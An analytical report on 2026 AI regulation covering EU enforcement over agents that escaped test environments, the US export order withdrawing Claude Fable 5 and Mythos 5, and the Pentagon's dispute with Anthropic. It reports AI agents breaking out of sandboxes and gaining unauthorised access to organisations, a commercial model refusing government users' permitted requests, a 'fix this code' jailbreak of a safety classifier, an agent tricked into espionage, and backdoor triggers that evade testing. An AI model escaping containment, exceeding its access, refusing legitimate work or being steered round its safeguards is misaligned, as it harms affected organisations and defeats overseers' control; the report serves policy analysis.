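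*Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, argues more broadly that the Act's division of enforcement work, reliance on industry self-regulation and limited public resources fit conventional AI systems better than agents. The hospital's case partly supports this criticism. No rule prevents an authority from examining the whole chain, but the authority would have to combine evidence from a developer, an integrator and a hospital, none of which it supervises alone.

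### The Commission's powers over foreign companies

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million (€15 million / 0.03). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

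The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) compares this reach to that of the EU's data-protection law and warns researchers outside Europe that they may have to comply if their work falls outside the Act's research exceptions. Foreign providers of general-purpose models must generally appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact.

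When the AI Office inspects companies whose AI systems it supervises, its officials can enter premises, copy records and question staff, but only at premises in the EU. For a model on American servers, the Commission would have to request access through the model's interface or ask for its source code, and punish a refusal with a fine or a market restriction. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This would give assessors like METR legal backing for their questions, but they would still be testing from outside unless the company let them in.

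A market restriction is the Commission's strongest power, but it would disrupt every European product built on the model, including the hospital's agent. The power also works only on companies that want European customers, because a company that leaves the EU market escapes much of the Act.

The AI Office needs staff to use any of these powers. The Omnibus provides for adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, said the office has the legal tools but needs more political backing, money and expertise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing wider criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

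### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It then turned to the Hugging Face intrusion and to an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing that summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

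In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they affected organisations based in the EU. Officially, it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies, so it has not found that either company broke the law.

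A simpler possible breach concerns an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report about the incident that the Act required. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happens during testing, but if it did require this report, it already covers at least some of it.

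### Whether the research exemption covers escaped agents

The Act excludes models and systems made solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* applies this exception to medicine, where a trial connected to a system's clinical purpose may count as real-world testing, while purely technical checks may remain part of development.

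Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exclusion covers the summer's incidents. He told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act's definition of real-world testing supports his argument, because it describes a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent's escape from a sandbox is hardly that. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, similarly told Soares that the Act is product legislation, focused on when something enters the market.

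The Commission has made two statements about how the Act applies during a model's development, and they are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that providers of advanced models have duties from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. But an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

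The broader answer has some support in the Act's text. A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before training ends. That duty would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The narrower answer is easier to reconcile with the exclusion, but under it the AI Office couldn't enforce containment until a model had escaped. According to Constantin, the office already asks in its requests whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

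The exclusion for work before release may apply differently to the two kinds of model in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage, so Scannell's argument is strong for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is a commercial product. If it was already on the EU market in July, the exclusion would be much harder to apply to it, even though OpenAI was running it in a test. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the incidents instead as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI took adequate precautions, without having to show that it had put an escaped agent into service.

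The duties have applied since August 2025, but the intrusions took place before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct before that date. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle both this question and the scope of the exclusion.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That seems too confident while the scope of those rules is disputed. The available remedies are also poorly suited to such cases. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut down the model and now uses another. OpenAI has already shut down its research model, so withdrawing that model from the market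 would achieve nothing. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead require limits on internet access until a company fixes its safety problems. Such an order would directly address the weakness that let the agents out, but only if the Act covers testing.

### One set of rules for 27 countries

Supporters of the Act argue that common rules help AI products move between member states. This would benefit the hospital's integrator, which could sell a high-risk triage agent in all 27 countries with one technical file and one assessment, when it might otherwise face 27 sets of national requirements. The benefit is largest for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for them, while national authorities supervise most other systems and may interpret the same rules differently. Common rules also don't make software compatible, so two hospitals could both comply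 with the Act and still be unable to exchange appointment data.

Critics reply that the AI Act keeps products out of Europe, but two products held back in 2024 are not good evidence for this. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, in a dispute mainly about personal data.

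The Omnibus is better evidence for the critics, because the European Parliament and Council conceded in it that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. They attributed this to late standards and delays in setting up national bodies, which suggests that the burden came partly from unfinished rules, not just strict ones. Postponement gives the EU time to finish the rules, but it also leaves people who deal with high-risk systems without the Act's main protections for at least another 16 months.

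The Act could also keep products out of particular uses while leaving them on sale. A developer or integrator that wants to avoid the cost of supporting high-risk systems can forbid customers to build them, and Article 25's exemption encourages this. Hospitals might then have the best models for scheduling but not for triage, where better performance would matter more. The AI Office can recommend voluntary contract terms for suppliers of high-risk systems, and these could encourage suppliers to charge for the extra documents and testing instead of refusing the work.

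## The American order that withdrew two AI models worldwide in June 2026

In June 2026, the United States government sent a letter based on export law that stopped two of the world's most capable AI models in a single evening. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. By contrast, as of early December 2026 the European Commission had used its new powers over AI models only to ask developers for information.

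### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against attack. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards before the launch.

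At 5.21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either of two AI models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

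If an American hospital had been using the scheduling agent from the earlier example, the developer would have seen requests from the integrator's account, but not whether the clerk behind each one was American or Canadian. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to check users' nationality.

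On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. That would make sense if the government mainly cared about who was using the models, since it can vet 100 organisations but not the general public.

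The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible.

### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Elly Rostoum's essay for the think tank CEPA, they took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added code with deliberately planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to fix the code instead, it complied. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model found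 several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, recounts the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the letter contained no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to CEPA, Anthropic also says that the government gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. Both sides may be describing the same conversation, since a company given 90 minutes to withdraw its main product would probably object, and officials may have taken the objection as a refusal.

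Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak gave attackers any new capability. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic showed Amazon's paper to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the export controls "harm US cybersecurity". Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the repairs, so a model that won't help with this work is less useful to them.

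Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert it approached. The government could have answered with its own tests, but its public case rested largely on Sacks's description. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. A request to fix code might also have worked on a subtle, undiscovered flaw in banking software, which Fable 5 could perhaps have found and Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but a comparison on easy problems can't establish that.

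Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that could make such disputes easier to settle. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because "fix this code" is an obvious request. The two sides would still have needed to test how many kinds of attack it helped with, and could have started with that test.

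Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding work more often. If one request in 10,000 were malicious and the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the others, it would block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one it caught. Many of those harmless requests would come from security teams, because their requests resemble an attacker's, as Hugging Face found in July.

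### Weights, outputs and remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American export controls on civilian technology with military uses. It can make new rules through a slow process that includes public comment, or send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters suit emergencies, but they go to particular companies, so other developers can't tell from them what conduct to avoid.

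According to Mayer Brown, the letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

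The order reached Anthropic's staff through a rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. According to Rozenshtein, the rule covers only people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban locks most engineers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. That probably overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Rozenshtein adds that the ban could still exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

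How far export law reaches depends on what the government is trying to control, so the effect on the European hospital in the earlier example would be very different in each case.

| What the government controls | What counts as an export | Effect on the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Sending the weights abroad, or releasing them to foreign staff | None if the model runs on American servers; the cloud company may need a licence to host it in Europe |
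| Dangerous outputs | Giving a foreign user controlled information, such as how to build attack software | Probably none, because it only books appointments |
| Remote access | Letting a foreign person use the running model | The agent stops unless the developer gets a licence |

Rozenshtein thinks the law applies most clearly to weights, because they are the technology itself. Outputs are arguably covered too, since the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A developer could comply with a control on outputs by improving its filters, which is roughly how the dispute ended. The letter instead restricted all foreign access, and Rozenshtein argues that the government would have to justify this by showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

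The legal basis for restricting remote access is the weakest. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over such use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that authority now. The bill is useful evidence of this but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

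The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the government can use the same legal theory again without a ruling against it.

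### From chips to a running service

American controls on AI began with hardware. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered both chips and models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

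The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, and didn't cover open-weight models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the administration promised a replacement but didn't say what form it would take.

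Thirteen months later, the letter to Anthropic extended export controls to a running service. It lacked the Diffusion Rule's two main advantages, a predictable threshold for developers and an exception for allied countries. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will pass 10²⁶ operations, but nobody could have predicted that a request to fix code would trigger a worldwide withdrawal.

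Control over a service is easier to use than control over chips or weights. The government can't easily get back a chip that has shipped or weights that someone has copied. It can cut off a hosted model within hours, even for customers who have relied on it for months, and restore access just as quickly. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought the United States had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries out of internet communications. Export law now appears to provide one for hosted AI models, at least until a court rules otherwise.

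### The voluntary review and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

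The order states that this part doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security, an online law journal, that the administration would in any case have needed new legislation, or an existing statute that the order doesn't invoke, to create a licensing system lawfully. But the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore send Anthropic its letter without breaching the order, although the letter made the word "voluntary" much less convincing.

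On 26 June, two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 partners that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected a staggered release but nothing this strict, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Altman told staff that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others, and said it shouldn't become the default.

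On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. That same day, OpenAI's own agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began the activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Limits on the model's release couldn't prevent this, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

The America First Policy Institute calls a related gap the undisclosed-models loophole. The June controls named particular models, so Anthropic's foreign staff could have used a stronger successor that the government knew little about. The institute proposes extending oversight to any system at least as capable as a developer's best current model, whatever its stage of development. That would bring oversight closer to where the Hugging Face incident began, but it would help only if officials also examined how developers contain their models.

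Anthropic made four commitments when Fable 5 returned. It will give the government early access to models that advance national-security capabilities and to their safeguards, quickly report significant jailbreaks and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a shared, voluntary standard for the industry. These commitments build on nearly two years of earlier cooperation. But Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. It is hard to call promises made under that pressure entirely voluntary.

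### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House said it had finished the framework for voluntary review by its 1 August deadline. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the documents under freedom-of-information law and sued on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

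Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created the system, but the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. He says companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

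People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that an order advertised as voluntary had created involuntary preapproval. In July, a CNBC story republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't grant approval for private companies' releases.

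That denial is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.6, which is Conner's best example. OpenAI had finished the model and wanted to sell it widely, but held it back until the government agreed. Fable 5 fits his argument less well, because Anthropic launched it without a licence and the government intervened afterwards. Both cases date from the same month, before the framework existed. "Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of June and early July, but outsiders can't tell how well it describes the system since August.

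An ordinary licensing system would in some ways be better for developers, because a company would know how to apply, what standard it had to meet and where to appeal. A secret framework also makes favouritism hard for the public to detect. Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

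### The case for a power to stop a model

Many critics of the June order still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Outside assessors such as METR can't stop a release, and a company has strong commercial reasons to keep selling. Attackers have already misused AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into spying on about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security.

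Anthropic agrees in principle that government should be able to block AI models. Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for a government power to "block or deter deployment" of models that independent assessment shows to be unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order had no such protection. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and applied no agreed threshold.

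The lack of a threshold matters because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic argued that developers would have to stop releasing frontier models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, so it was easy to suspect that the government was punishing the company. Published criteria would protect developers from this kind of abuse and would protect officials who act in good faith from being suspected of it.

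Publishing detailed tests would be a mistake, because they could show attackers what to look for and help developers train their models to pass. A writer for Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether the government will review their model. Conner proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn a decision.

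Speed is the main difficulty for any such process. The government can't wait for a hearing if a serious jailbreak is spreading online, but it could act first and justify the action soon afterwards. A law could let the Commerce Department suspend a model for 72 hours on a credible report, then require written findings from a separate technical body to extend the suspension. Under that law, the June suspension would have run out on the evening of Monday, 15 June. Anthropic had said on the first night that other public models could find the same flaws, so the technical body could have checked this claim over the weekend. If it had agreed, Fable 5 would have been back about two weeks earlier. If it had found that the jailbreak also worked on harder problems, the government would have had a much better case for keeping the model suspended.

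The Commerce Department already has a suitable group of testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and its staff might hesitate to contradict their own secretary. A technical body outside the department would be more independent.

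### Allies and customers

Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. They lost access along with everyone else the week before G7 leaders met in France. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on advanced chips for China.

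A week before the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off allied governments, the United States had acted to protect itself from the same risk. A presidential memorandum of 5 June required national-security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

Woodward and Rogoyski say that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy, and they recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee would be of little use unless it bound the American government, because a developer can't promise to defy an export order. A contract with the developer could still require prompt notice, a refund and help moving to another model.

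Competitors quickly exploited the order. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face later used in its investigation, and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised one "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. The order may explain the marketing and perhaps the timing, but these organisations must have started work on their models well before 12 June.

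A cheaper precaution for an ordinary customer was to test a fallback model in advance. The order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, and the older ones kept working throughout. If the hospital's agent had run on Fable 5, an integrator that had already tested it on Opus 4.8 could have switched that evening, and patients might not have noticed. Switching would have been harder for a hospital that needed Fable 5's extra ability or whose integrator had never tested an alternative. A future order could cover every model a company sells, so the safer fallback is a model from a different supplier, preferably one in another country or one that the integrator can run itself.

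## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In February 2026, the US government began removing Anthropic from its own systems, more than three months before its export order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. The dispute was over who decides how a military may use a commercial AI model. Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under laws meant to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems.

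### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used a separate version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than the public version. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always included the two limits.

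That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Dario Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to keep using and essential to the military.

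Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March.

### What the designation does

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the designation. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this, but Hegseth never withdrew the announcement.

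The designation rests on two statutes. One lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from systems used for national security. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an agency bar a supplier from working for it as a contractor or subcontractor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

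Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's products. Hegseth also demanded that Anthropic keep serving the military for up to six months. A gradual transition is sensible for any important software, but this one suggests that officials did not expect imminent sabotage.

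Contractors have to work out how far the exclusion reaches. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon flight-planning software that uses Claude to summarise weather reports. The exclusion clearly covers that use. If the company also uses Claude in its own office to write job advertisements, that should be allowed, because the rules for national-security systems exempt equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if the company used Claude to write some of the product's code a year earlier. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis" over work of this kind.

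Many contractors may decide it is safest to drop Claude altogether, one of the options that Blank Rome lawyers raise in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, so the exclusion can spread well beyond what the law requires. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the military, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That estimate includes Hegseth's wider boycott, which Judge Lin has blocked since 26 March.

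### What Anthropic can still control

Much of the case depends on what a developer can do to a model running on a customer's isolated network. The table is based on the evidence Anthropic gave Judge Lin, which the government did not rebut.

| Means of control | Before delivery | Once the model runs on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in refusals | Anthropic trains them into the model | They stay as they are, and the Pentagon can test for them |
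| Usage terms | Anthropic negotiates them | Anthropic can't enforce them technically or see what users ask |
| Monitoring | Anthropic supplies a monitor that scores requests for risk | The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores |
| Updates | Anthropic trains a complete replacement model | The Pentagon and cloud companies test it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it |
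| Shutdown | Anthropic can refuse to supply the model | Anthropic can't shut it down |

Isolation here protects the customer from interference by the developer. In June, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in one evening because it had access to the systems running the model. It can't switch off a copy of Claude on a closed military network or check whether the Pentagon is keeping to the two limits, so the limits gave Anthropic grounds to object but no way to enforce them.

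The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and he repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version before delivering it. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

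Judge Lin gave the poisoning argument little weight because the Pentagon tests each model before using it. That seems to put a little too much trust in testing, since testers mostly find the faults they think to look for. A model trained to fail only when a request mentions a particular place could pass thousands of tests. But any developer's model could contain such a fault. The Pentagon could also protect itself by keeping the version it had already tested, though it would miss later improvements.

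The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, put more weight on built-in refusals. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. The majority was probably referring in part to a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which the government cited repeatedly in California. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Lin saw this as a routine customer problem, but it also supports the majority's point that a developer's choices can stop a government from getting work done, even if nobody intends harm.

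The majority also cited a dispute over an overseas military operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Anthropic couldn't have stopped the model even if it had objected. But an objection could have affected the operation if the supplier had hesitated, so the Pentagon had some reason to worry. The Pentagon could have addressed this by requiring the supplier to keep the service running during any disagreement.

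### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes have different routes for judicial review. Judge Lin blocked one designation on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other, giving more weight to the military's control of its technology during "an active military conflict" than to one company's financial losses. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

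| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on national-security systems | The 2018 Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
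| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the designation | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement. It is hard to call a company an adversary merely for openly insisting on a contract term, but "any person" plainly includes an American supplier. The meaning of "otherwise manipulate" is less clear. If it covers any control over how a product behaves, every company that builds a refusal into its software could be a supply-chain risk. If it covers only acts similar to sabotage, which appears earlier in the definition, Anthropic's openly stated limits probably fall outside it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described in its own words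 the threats it had in mind.

The courts drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from largely the same events. Judge Lin pointed out that Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as a reason for the higher risk. No official had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This email is strong evidence against the official explanation, because someone who feared sabotage would be unlikely to be so keen to sign.

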